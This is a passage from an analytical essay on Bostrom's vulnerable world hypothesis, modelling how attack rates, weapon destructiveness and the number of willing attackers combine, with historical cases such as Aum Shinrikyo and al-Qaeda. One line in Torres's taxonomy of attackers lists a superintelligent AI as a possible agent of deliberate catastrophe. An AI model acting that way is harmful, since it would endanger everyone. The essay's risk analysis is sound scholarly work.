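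A related dispute concerns the definition of a Type-1 vulnerability. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that worldwide surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient against an engineered pathogen, because good vaccines or protective equipment could also work. A commenter replied that a black ball devastates civilization by default, so assuming one already means assuming that protective equipment won't save us. Tabarrok answered that surveillance is necessary only if the definition "trivially assumes that it is".

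Both have a point. The definition rules out the protection that people would have by default, but it leaves open that they could develop protection later, and Bostrom himself says that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes affordable. So the need for surveillance does not follow from the definition alone. No definition can settle whether the urn contains such a technology.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks the question-begging lies instead in the premise that "technological development continues". He finds this premise ambiguous because it assumes that development will go on in its present unplanned way. All three features, he says, become relevant only after a dangerous technology exists, so they leave out the anarchy in the process of invention. This criticism of the features seems too strong, since a world with strong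 global governance could use it to control research as well as weapons. But he is right that the definition doesn't mention anarchy in invention, which the name "semi-anarchic" might lead readers to expect.

### What could count as evidence

The vulnerable world hypothesis may be impossible to test, even if it is meaningful. Tabarrok says that statistics cannot decide it until people draw a black ball or empty the urn. Nielsen agrees that it isn't testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible technologies and every combination in which they might coexist. Even inventing a cheap way to wipe everyone out would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. The hypothesis also matters most before anyone has tested it.

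Nielsen answers that evidence can make the hypothesis more or less plausible without settling it. He counts fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics in its favor because people probably could not have foreseen these dangers. But the economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that individuals or small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs, planes or computers. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons. The index rose sharply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 was about as lethal per dollar as a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.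 Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

This is decent evidence against a steady trend toward easy nukes, but weaker evidence against the sudden jump the thought experiment describes. For example, a graph of explosives up to 1938 would not have shown that the atomic bomb was coming.

Ćirković would rather find out what is in the urn by mapping possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. The map would show which lines of research lead somewhere dangerous, and he wants it partly so that people can judge whether the hypothesis is true. He compares it to the mental picture that lets a good mechanic find a fault without knowing every part of the car, but a mechanic has seen many broken cars of the same kind. A map detailed enough to locate easy nukes would also come close to being a recipe for them, which is the problem the imagined Szilard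 faced.

### The Friendly World Hypothesis

Skeptics can adopt Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make it "near-inevitable that civilization will be extinguished", even if they stay in the semi-anarchic default condition.

Nielsen wanted his alternative to be interesting in itself, so he did not simply negate Bostrom's hypothesis. The negation would say only that technology could keep developing without ever making devastation extremely likely in the default condition. That is a weak claim, since someone could hold it and still think humanity faced terrible odds. Nielsen sees many possible positions between the two hypotheses.

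They also set different bars for harm, so both could be true. A technology that would, by default, almost certainly kill a fifth of the world's people but leave the rest able to rebuild would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If nothing worse ever came along, civilization would never face near-inevitable extinction, so the world would also count as friendly. Both could also be false. If continued development had a 30 per cent chance of producing a civilization-ending technology, and would otherwise produce nothing very dangerous, it would be wrong to say either that such a technology will arrive or that its arrival is extremely unlikely.

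Nielsen says he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and supported open, aggressive research with limits only on plainly harmful uses. He now doubts that this principle should hold forever. He also thinks people's views depend a good deal on their training, because physicists and chemists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce shocking results and economists mostly haven't. He had expected people to divide into those who think cheap recipes for catastrophe are possible and those who don't, but he found a third group who would rather not discuss the question. In his view, they have in effect accepted the friendly world without having to argue for it.

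## How ease, destructiveness and numbers of people combine

A technology can be a Type-1 vulnerability because it is extremely easy to use or because a single use does enormous harm. Bostrom argues that the more destruction one attack causes, the harder it can be to carry out and still endanger civilization. He compares three imagined weapons.

In Bostrom's "very easy nukes" scenario, anyone, however unskilled, can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which he says would definitely be a vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotonnes. Bostrom thinks this might not quite be a vulnerability because most cities would probably survive, although the threat from a well-funded group such as al-Qaeda or the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo would grow substantially. In "moderately easy bio-doom",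 the same effort produces a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, which he counts as a vulnerability.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the damage per attack matters. Suppose that ten groups a year finish the work and carry out an attack. If each uses a small nuclear bomb that kills 50,000 people, half a million people die every year, and at that rate it would take 2,400 years to kill 15 per cent of today's population. If the groups use the pathogen instead, the first attack is enough to kill that many people.

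Ease also depends on how many people have to work together. If one person in a million were willing to join such a plot, the chance that five people picked at random would all be willing would be one in 10^30. Real groups have far better prospects because they recruit among people who already share a cause, but anyone they approach might go to the police. The easy-nukes scenario lacks this obstacle because, as Bostrom points out, the attackers don't need to coordinate.

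### Counting the attacks

Let N be the number of empowered actors, meaning the people or groups able to use the weapon. Let p be the probability that any one of them tries in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks per year, usually written λ, is

λ = N × p × s

If 100,000 people could use a weapon, each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, and half the attempts succeeded, the expected number of successful attacks per year (λ) would be 0.05, or one every 20 years on average.

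If people act independently, the chance of at least one attack in a year has the same formula as the chance that at least one physicist publishes the secret, with ps in place of p. When ps is tiny, this chance is almost exactly 1 − e^(−λ). Over t years it is 1 − e^(−λt), if nothing changes. In the example, the chance is about 5 per cent in one year and 92 per cent in fifty.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* applies the same curve to natural dangers. Humans have existed for so long that they would be very unlikely to have survived a high natural extinction rate, and the paper rules out rates above about 1 in 14,000 a year. This limit offers no reassurance about a new weapon. If somebody had invented one last year and λ were 0.05, people would have had a 95 per cent chance of surviving the year, so they could learn almost nothing about the risk from having survived.

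With a weapon like easy nukes, devastation depends on whether the number of attacks reaches some large total. If the attackers act independently, devastation is almost certain when the expected number of attacks is somewhat above that total, and very unlikely when it is somewhat below. Suppose devastation takes 1,200 attacks. The chance of reaching that number is over 99 per cent if the expected number is 1,300, but well under 1 per cent if it is 1,100.

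Bostrom says that the existence of hundreds of city-destroyers "almost follows from the law of large numbers". He also assumes that any randomly selected person has a "small but appreciable" chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction. The number of attackers depends heavily on that chance. In a population of eight billion, one in a million gives 8,000 attackers, but one in a billion gives only eight. The law of large numbers lets us predict the count only if we already know the probability from some other source.

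### One in a million against the 15 per cent threshold

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment would deter. He says that if each of them destroyed a city, civilization could not endure the attacks. Elsewhere he says that only hundreds of attackers would be needed. That figure can be checked against his own threshold of 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion deaths. The number of attacks needed to reach that threshold depends on how many people each one kills.

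| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed to kill 1.2 billion people | Successful attackers as a share of the world's people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 12,000 | 1.5 in a million |
| 1 million | 1,200 | 0.15 in a million |
| 4 million | 300 | 0.04 in a million |
| 100 million | 12 | 1.5 in a billion |
| 1.2 billion | 1 | 1 in 8 billion |

The Hiroshima bomb killed very roughly 100,000 people. With bombs that deadly, even 8,000 attackers would fall short of the threshold. If each bomb killed a million people, 8,000 attackers would be more than enough, but a few hundred would not. Three hundred attacks would meet the threshold only if they killed an average of at least 4 million people each.

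There are few places where a bomb could do that. In 2018 the United Nations counted 548 cities with at least a million inhabitants, home to about 1.7 billion people in total. Killing 1.2 billion people in those cities would mean killing about 70 per cent of their residents. The attackers would also distribute their bombs inefficiently. If one person in a million would attack, wherever they lived, and each struck at home, a city of 10 million could expect ten bombs, while a city of one million could expect one and would have a 37 per cent chance of escaping altogether. Later bombs would kill fewer people in a city that earlier ones had ruined, and thousands of attackers would live in smaller towns, where there were fewer people to kill.

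The explosions alone probably would not kill 15 per cent of humanity if the bombs were like the one dropped on Hiroshima. Larger bombs might, and Bostrom mentions a "metropolis-busting H-bomb" at one point. Famine and disease could also kill many survivors once ports, hospitals and fuel supplies were gone. But his economic test, a lasting fall in world GDP of more than half, looks much easier to meet, because big cities produce a disproportionate share of the world's output and people would flee the ones still standing. It is plausible that the ruin of a few hundred cities would devastate civilization, but mainly through economic collapse and deaths in the aftermath.

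The speed of the attacks also matters. "One in a million" gives the number of people who would attack, but the formula requires a yearly rate. If all 8,000 attacked in the first year, the world would lose about 22 cities or towns a day. If they spread their attacks evenly over 40 years, it would lose about four a week. That would still be ruinous, but governments would have a year or two to respond before losing several hundred of them.

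### Weapons that need only one user

The arithmetic is simpler when a single attack is enough to end civilization. The physician John Sotos worked out this case in a 2018 model of how long technological civilizations last. In his model, E is the number of people or groups who control a technology that could end civilization, and P is the yearly probability that any given one of them uses it successfully. EP is the λ in the formula above, so the chance that a civilization lasts t years is e^(−EPt). The median survival time, when that chance has fallen to one half, is ln 2/(EP), or about 0.7/(EP) years.

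If two leaders each have a 1 per cent chance per year of destroying civilization, the median survival time is 35 years. If 10,000 people can do it and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 70 years, and with a million such people it is about eight months. With a million people, each person's chance per year would have to be below one in a billion for the median to reach 1,000 years.

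For biotechnology, Sotos estimated E from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and found median survival times of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about how people would behave. A median of a century requires E × P to be 0.007, for example 70,000 people with a yearly probability of one in ten million each, or 7 million people with a probability of one in a billion each. Publication data can be used to estimate roughly how many people work with the relevant techniques, but nobody is known to be able to make a pathogen that would end civilization, so today's E may well be zero. The result is better read as a warning about what would happen if biology became that powerful and as many people still practiced it.

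In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), the mathematician Joshua Cooper proposes an explanation for the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that Earth is nothing special and the lack of evidence for alien civilizations. He argues that every community of organisms that becomes able to travel in space will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

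The claim that every civilization disappears is very strong, even if the yearly risk is high. Sotos calculated that only one civilization in 10^24 would be left after 80 times the median survival time, because half disappear in each median period and 2^80 is about 10^24. But this assumes that they all face the same risk forever. If one civilization in a thousand reduced its risk to almost nothing, about one in a thousand would survive, and a galaxy that had produced millions of civilizations would still contain thousands. The argument therefore depends on practically no civilization ever solving the problem, and a high starting risk does not explain why that would be so.

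The same multiplication can describe much less destructive attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the chance that a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His inputs are how many people have various levels of scientific training, what share of them could make such a virus, how often police or other safeguards would stop them, and how many would try in a given year. By his central estimates, about 89,000 people could make such a virus, and about one attack in five would start an epidemic. The resulting yearly probability of such an epidemic is 0.15 per cent, which gives a median wait of about 460 years.

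Righetti's 90 per cent range is wide, running from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year, so the median wait could be anywhere from about 50 to 3,500 years. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, reviewed the model and gave a median of 0.1 per cent. Righetti's typical epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. That is a catastrophe by ordinary standards, but the 15 per cent threshold requires nearly 500 times as many deaths. Only a far deadlier virus would bring this danger close to "moderately easy bio-doom".

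Righetti's work also shows why N and p cannot be treated as independent. He considers a future where AI systems enable another 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also help them plan attacks. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, to 981,000, but the yearly probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, to 1 per cent. He assumes that these new people would be less likely to try than trained laboratory biologists, even after the AI help doubled their rate of trying. Making a weapon easier to use can change who is able to use it, how many of them try, and how often they succeed.

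Past attacks suggest a much lower risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a pattern in chemical and biological attacks, in which each tenfold rise in the number of deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. Its model, which the paper labels "naive", extrapolates this pattern a very long way and implies that about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. By the same rule, about one in 35,000 would kill at least 1.2 billion. At one attack a year, the median wait for an attack that deadly would be about 24,000 years.

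Bostrom expects collapse within a few years in the "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario. A median time to collapse of three years would require one successful group about every four years. The two figures differ enormously because the extrapolation describes what attackers have managed with the weapons available to them, whereas in the thought experiment every successful release kills billions. The historical pattern is a good reason to think that no such weapon exists today, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if someone invented one.

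### Why halving the residual might help so little

Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by about 5 or 10 per cent, rather than by half. He reasons that nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be.

Let R be the size of the apocalyptic residual and K the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization with the new technology. Devastation happens if R is at least as large as K. Bostrom suggests a prior for K (a probability assigned before seeing the evidence) that is roughly uniform on a logarithmic scale, so K is about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. For example, he suggests that a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people may be about as likely to let that person kill one million as ten million,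 a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, the residual is by definition large enough to cause devastation, so K lies somewhere between 1 and R. Cutting the residual to R/2 averts the disaster only if K happens to lie between R/2 and R. On a logarithmic scale that interval always has the same length, log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. The whole range from 1 to R has length log₁₀ R. The share of the risk that halving removes is therefore

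0.3 / log₁₀ R

If the residual is 1,000 people, the range covers three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and halving the residual removes 10 per cent of the risk. Halving removes just under 8 per cent if the residual is 8,000 people, and 5 per cent if it is a million, where the range covers six orders of magnitude. Bostrom doesn't set out these steps, but his two figures match ranges of six and three orders of magnitude.

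The result is quite sensitive to the prior. In his own example, the least destructive version of the technology kills a million people per user, so it takes at most 1,200 users to kill 15 per cent of humanity. Halving a residual of 8,000 users would make no difference, because the remaining 4,000 would still be enough in all five cases. But more destructive technologies might be rarer. If a technology that killed ten times as many people were a third as likely, as with the attacks in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, halving the same residual would remove about 30 per cent of the risk. There is no strong reason to think that inventions follow the same rule as attacks, but there isn't much evidence for a uniform prior either.

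The argument also leaves out time. It compares the number of willing people with the number needed, as though they would all eventually act and nothing else would change in the meantime. When a single attack is enough, halving the residual halves λ and doubles the median survival time. An extra three years could be decisive if a vaccine were nearly finished.

Halving the residual reduces the risk by a larger proportion when fewer attacks are expected to begin with. If people could expect five civilization-ending attacks over some period, halving the number would lower the chance of at least one from 99.3 to 91.8 per cent, a modest gain close to Bostrom's estimate. If they could expect only 0.1 attacks, the chance would fall by almost half, from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. This fits an exception that Bostrom makes. When a dangerous technology is new, perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of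 laboratory can use it, and he thinks that closer screening of job applicants could then meaningfully reduce the risk.

### Copycats, crackdowns and failed attempts

The formula treats attackers as independent, but real attackers copy one another. Bostrom expects that after the first nuclear attack, people everywhere would be aware that a person could cause this kind of destruction. If each attack inspires an average of m further attacks, and m is below 1, the total is multiplied by 1/(1 − m), so it doubles when m is 0.5 and increases tenfold when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, attacks keep leading to more attacks until the police stop them or willing people or worthwhile targets run out. A survey of people's intentions before the first attack could therefore badly underestimate the residual. Copying matters less with a pathogen that ends civilization on its first release, though a failed attempt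 could still inspire others.

Attackers can also resemble each other because they belong to the same movement, and this can lower the risk from a weapon that needs only one user. If such attacks average one per decade and the attackers are independent, the chance of at least one attack in a given decade is 63 per cent. If the average is the same but attackers come only in groups of five, because a cult produces them, one group appears every 50 years on average, and the chance of any attack in a given decade falls to 18 per cent.

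The probability of an attack is unlikely to stay constant. Each bomber who dies or goes to prison leaves one fewer person willing to attack, and governments would try to prevent further attacks. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With easy nukes, the outcome could depend on whether such measures took effect faster than copycat attacks spread. A pathogen could kill billions in the first attack, so there might be no second attack to prevent.

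Even if the yearly risk is constant, nobody knows what it is, and putting an average guess into the formula gives the wrong chance of survival. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. The chance of surviving a century is about 90 per cent in the first case and close to zero in the second, so the overall chance is the average of the two, about 45 per cent. Using the average yearly risk of about 5 per cent instead would give a chance of less than 1 per cent.

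Many attempts would also fail. In the formula, a tenfold cut in the success rate has the same effect as a tenfold cut in the number of people able to attack. With 8,000 would-be bombers and a million deaths per bomb, police would need to stop 85 per cent of the bombers to limit deaths to 15 per cent of humanity. If they stopped 90 per cent, the remaining 800 would kill about 10 per cent of humanity and probably still wreck the world economy.

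These figures assume that each attacker has a separate chance of getting through, but a security measure may work against either nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Suppose a new detector has a 90 per cent chance of catching all 8,000 attackers and a 10 per cent chance of being useless. On average 800 get through, as before. If each attacker carries a pathogen that can end the world with a single release, the world has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with this detector, whereas it would have no chance if 800 attackers got through. If each carries a bomb that kills a million people, stopping exactly 90 per cent of the bombers would keep deaths below the 15 per cent threshold, but the all-or-nothing detector leaves a 10 per cent chance that all 8,000 attacks succeed.

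## How many people would use such a weapon

All of these calculations depend on how many people would try to use the weapon. Bostrom gives no data for his figure of one person in a million, but he lists the motives he has in mind: ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge for perceived injustice, extortion, delusion or mental illness, and curiosity. Few of these involve wanting humanity to end, but a person could have a motive to use a weapon that destroys one city at a time without wanting that.

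### The doomsday button

The philosopher Émile Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complains that researchers had studied dangerous technologies in detail but lumped the possible users together as "terrorists" or "psychopaths". Torres imagines a world where every citizen has access to a "doomsday button" and asks who would push it on purpose. Anyone who did so to cause extinction would have to place little value on their own survival and be "omnicidal", meaning they wanted everyone else to die too.

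Most violent people are not both suicidal and omnicidal. Suicide bombers usually die for the sake of a group that they want to survive, and a government that fights for territory would gain nothing from human extinction. The Irish Republican Army, an example from Torres's *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), could not have won Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity. Someone who only wanted to cripple civilization permanently would not need to be both suicidal and omnicidal, and might not want to kill anybody.

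Torres sorts the agents who might cause such a catastrophe deliberately into five categories:

- Idiosyncratic actors have private grudges. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, and could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria if their propane bombs had gone off. Torres thinks this category probably has the most members.
- Some ecoterrorists want humans gone for the sake of other species, while others, like Kaczynski, want only to end industrial civilization.
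- Religious terrorists are most dangerous when they believe that the world must be destroyed in order to be saved.
- Rogue states are unlikely to want extinction, but one of them might impose a permanent worldwide tyranny.
- A superintelligent AI would count as an agent in its own right.

Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill both itself and everyone else. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997, for example, left other people alone. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) reports that the terrorism scholars Kallenborn and Ackerman later searched the literature, in 2023, and found no group with both the will and the means to destroy humanity.

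But the button test is too strict for easy nukes. Harris and Klebold would count if they would have used a nuclear bomb on their school, whatever they thought of the rest of humanity. A grudge and a willingness to die are not enough to count, however. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a welder in a long zoning dispute with his Colorado town, armored a bulldozer, knocked down one building after another and then shot himself. Nobody else died, and some sympathetic residents said he had gone out of his way not to hurt anyone, so he might well have refused to use a nuclear bomb.

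The test is too lenient in another respect, because someone could push a button in a moment of despair that would pass before they had finished building even a simple bomb.

Some people might also cause a disaster without meaning to. Torres imagines 500 people with access to a doomsday button, each with a 1 per cent chance per decade of pushing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them pushes it within a decade is over 99 per cent. These numbers are hypothetical, but easy nukes would carry a similar risk from people who only wanted to see whether the method worked.

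### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. After the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes, it began trying to bring the apocalypse about. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons programs from interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of them on death row.

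The cult's biological program was large but killed nobody. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same research on the cult, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it made an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. Members sprayed it from trucks near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The cult also produced 10 to 20 tons of anthrax slurry, with no better results. Bleek thinks Aum most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium.

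The cult's chemists were more successful. They made the nerve agent sarin, which the cult released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Accounts of the subway attack often say that 5,000 or more people were injured. Ballard, Pate and colleagues (2005), in *Chronology of Aum Shinrikyo's CBW Activities*, count just over 1,000, of whom 984 had only slight injuries.

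About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle personally carried out the cult's crimes. That is roughly one in 800 of its Japanese members, or one in ten million of Japan's population at the time. The rate among members is a poor guide to anyone else, because they had chosen to join an apocalyptic cult. The national rate, a tenth of Bostrom's one in a million, is closer to a minimum for Japan, since it leaves out everyone who would have done the same but never met Asahara. The perpetrators also followed one man's orders rather than deciding independently, and Bleek notes that their earlier crimes made it hard for them to leave.

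Scholars disagree about what Aum wanted. FJehn reports that the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members after the subway attack, concluded that they did not mean to annihilate humanity. They expected others to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan afterwards. Bleek thinks the cult came to believe it should hasten the end. Either way, its members do not meet Torres's test, since they intended to survive. But the cult bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium for nuclear weapons, so it would surely have been interested in a bomb made of glass and metal.

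Al-Qaeda's aims were more conventional, but it too wanted weapons of mass destruction. In 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, by Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's work on this threat after the attacks of September 2001, describes a decade of attempts to steal or build a nuclear bomb. It also describes an anthrax project that bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, ran personally. By Mowatt-Larssen's account, bin Laden wanted such weapons to break American power and help bring down governments in the Islamic world. That political goal did not involve human extinction, but it did include a nuclear attack on an American city.

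In June 2003 the US government warned of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with such weapons within two years, but no such attack occurred. Mowatt-Larssen suggests that the American response after 2001 may have disrupted al-Qaeda's weapons programs, or that its leaders may have been unwilling to settle for a small attack. Zawahiri called off a planned cyanide attack on the New York subway in favor of "something better".

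These two cases show that organized groups with money and followers have wanted to kill people on this scale. They are very weak evidence of how many other people would want to, because almost all of those people would have had no realistic way to try and so would have left no record.

### Pilots, gunmen and hackers

Easy nukes would let people act alone, so a better guide to how many would use them is how often individuals who already have the means to kill many strangers do so. Airline pilots are probably the closest case. A pilot can kill a planeload of people within minutes, without helpers or extra materials, but would die too.

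Investigators attributed at least five airliner crashes between 1994 and 2015 to a pilot's deliberate act. The crashes killed 548 people, including 150 on a Germanwings flight in the French Alps in 2015. Some of the findings are disputed; Egypt rejected the American conclusion about a 1999 EgyptAir crash. If there were about 200,000 airline pilots in an average year, roughly one in a million deliberately crashed a plane each year. If everyone on Earth had the same means and acted at the same rate, there would be about 8,000 attacks every year, whereas Bostrom's figure gives about 8,000 attackers in total.

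This rate could be too low or too high. Airlines screen pilots for mental illness, which should make them safer than average. But most of these pilots seem to have wanted mainly to die, and the passengers died because they were on board. A suicidal person at home with a piece of glass and a battery could die without killing anyone else. It is also unclear whether someone who would kill 150 strangers would kill a million people, perhaps including his own family.

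Mass shooters set out to kill others. In the United States, roughly half a dozen people a year shoot dead at least four people in a public place, or about one person in 55 million. The same rate worldwide would give about 150 attackers a year. If each of them used a bomb that killed a million people, they would kill 15 per cent of humanity in about eight years. If only one in a hundred of them used such a bomb, killing that many would take about 800 years. America has many more such shootings than most rich countries, so its rate is probably too high for the world as a whole. On the other hand, the rate leaves out people who tried to kill at least four others and failed, and people who would have tried if they had had a gun.

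The most important factor is how sharply willingness falls as the number of victims rises, and neither rate measures it. Surveys would not help much either. Gizmodo's *Here's How Many Americans Have Ever Thought About Shooting Someone Else* reports survey data in which about 7 per cent of Americans, or more than 19 million people, had at some time thought about shooting another person. Very few of them can have committed a mass shooting. A survey also can't measure something as rare as one in a million, because far more people than that will tick the wrong box or answer as a joke.

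Bostrom compares the people who might use such a weapon to malicious hackers. Some hackers have shut down city services for ransom, and others have done expensive damage for political reasons or out of curiosity. He concedes that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, because these weapons are so much more destructive than today's cyberattacks. But he thinks the social and psychological factors may be similar.

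The comparison is good evidence that people with these motives will harm strangers when it is easy and safe for them. It is weaker evidence about the apocalyptic residual, because many hackers work from countries where they have little fear of arrest, and some hold back when the harm becomes too great. In May 2021 a criminal group called Conti crippled the computers of Ireland's public health service. Within a week it handed over the decryption tool for free, though it still threatened to publish patients' data. An attacker who regretted setting off a nuclear bomb would have no similar way to undo the damage.

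### Why so few attacks?

Skeptics reply that if thousands of people wanted to commit mass murder, there would be far more of it already. Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment now*, argues that only some people want mass murder, only a "sliver" of those could make an effective cyber or biological weapon, fewer still would succeed, and very few of those successes would end civilization. Suppose that one person in a million wants to use such a weapon, one in a thousand of those has the skill to make it, and one in ten of the skilled would succeed. In a world of 8 billion people, 8,000 would be willing, eight of those could make the weapon, and on average fewer than one would succeed.

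One reason terrorism scholars have given to expect few people to use such a weapon is that most violent groups have limited aims. The RAND analyst Brian Jenkins wrote in 1975 that terrorists want "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", and this was still the prevailing view two decades later, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. Aum and al-Qaeda are exceptions, but the maxim still fits groups that need public support.

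The other reason is incompetence. Aum had millions of dollars, a virologist and a medical doctor, and its biological weapons still failed. Bleek's account suggests that even with dangerous strains, the cult would have struggled to grow and spread them effectively. That makes it hard to believe, at least for biological weapons, The Strategist's suggestion that the cult could have killed tens of thousands with a little more time or luck. Sandberg and Nelson reached a similar conclusion with a 2020 model that FJehn describes, in which a would-be bioterrorist has to complete a chain of steps, such as testing the weapon and avoiding capture. Weak actors outnumber powerful ones in the model, but the powerful ones are more likely to complete every step.

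Kevin Kelly adds, in The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, that a more powerful weapon takes more people to build and run, and that some of those people will resist. Weapons experts told him that one person acting alone could kill several hundred people. Even the 19 hijackers of September 2001 killed an average of only about 150 people each.

The record of past forecasts also supports the skeptics. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Some 25 years later, no such attack had occurred.

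### Skill, motive and the first attack

Much of this evidence concerns skill, but the thought experiment assumes that no special skill is needed. In the example with 8,000 willing people, the world could easily go for decades without a successful attack. If the weapon then became simple enough for anyone to make and use, all 8,000 could attack, even though nobody's wishes had changed. The rarity of attacks with difficult weapons is therefore weak evidence of how many people would use an easy one. Kelly's argument has the same limitation, because nobody needs a team to build a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

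The example treats skill and motive as independent, but they may be linked. People who can finish a doctorate in biology may have more to lose than most and be less inclined to murder. If so, skill and murderous intent coincide less often today than multiplying their separate rates would suggest, and an easy weapon would remove this protection because using it wouldn't require the skill. This is plausible, but the known cases don't clearly support it. Kaczynski had a doctorate in mathematics. The FBI concluded that an Army microbiologist, Bruce Ivins, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Torres reports that the largest group within the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, consists of well-educated, technologically literate men.

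The skeptics have a stronger argument when it comes to *easy* methods, because people hardly ever use those for mass murder either. Almost any adult in a rich country can get a car or gasoline. In 2003 a man who set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, killed 192 people, and in 2016 a man who drove a truck through a crowd in Nice killed 86. If one person in a million were ready to kill as many strangers as possible by whatever means they had, there should be far more attacks like these.

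A more destructive weapon might appeal more to some attackers. Al-Qaeda's leaders rejected one attack as too small, although they could probably have carried it out, and Harris and Klebold wanted their attack on Columbine High School to be as spectacular as the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Other attackers would be horrified by such a weapon, including many who attack a school or an office because they hate particular people there. It isn't clear which group is larger.

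Another answer is that people would copy a first attack, as Bostrom expects, and there is some evidence for this. In November 1971 a hijacker known as D. B. Cooper parachuted out of an airliner with $200,000 in ransom money, and about fifteen people tried something similar the following year. Cars had existed for more than a century before the attack in Nice, but in the 16 months after it, attackers drove vehicles into crowds in Berlin, London, Stockholm, Barcelona and New York. Islamic State had been calling for such attacks since 2014, so Nice was not the only cause. The Tokyo subway attack was just as famous, but no wave of nerve-gas attacks followed, presumably because sarin is hard to make.

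Publicity therefore seems to matter most when the act is easy, as it would be with easy nukes. But the waves were small, bringing in perhaps a few dozen people out of the hundreds of millions who could have rented a truck or bought a plane ticket. A nuclear explosion would get far more attention, and nobody knows whether it would inspire many more people or repel them.

Pinker himself does not dismiss the extreme cases. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres's reply to him, quotes an earlier book in which Pinker says that terrorist attacks follow a power law, a pattern in which extreme events are "unlikely, but not astronomically unlikely". He adds that the pattern cannot show how likely the worst attacks are, because there is too little data on them. Torres thinks the possibility of such attacks justifies spending modest sums on the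 problem. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's.

### No good estimate

There is no good estimate of how many people would destroy a city if they could. FJehn's March 2026 review covers many kinds of possible attacker but does not count them. Righetti's 2025 model of bioterrorism includes a figure for how often capable people would try, but that figure concerns engineered viruses, and most people who could build an easy nuke have never worked in a laboratory.

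The number may also change over time. Torres expects climate change and species loss to produce more ecoterrorists and more apocalyptic movements. FJehn cites research on British elections which suggests that extremism may rise when people feel threatened. Drawing on work by Meggitt, FJehn also reports that groups such as Islamic State emphasize the end of the world more or less depending on how they are faring, which makes the label "apocalyptic" a poor guide to who is dangerous.

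One person in a million is a reasonable guess for how many people would use easy nukes, but one in a hundred million is also hard to rule out. At the lower rate, there would be about 80 attackers worldwide. They could cause the worst terrorist disaster in history, but they would probably destroy far fewer than the several hundred cities Bostrom has in mind.

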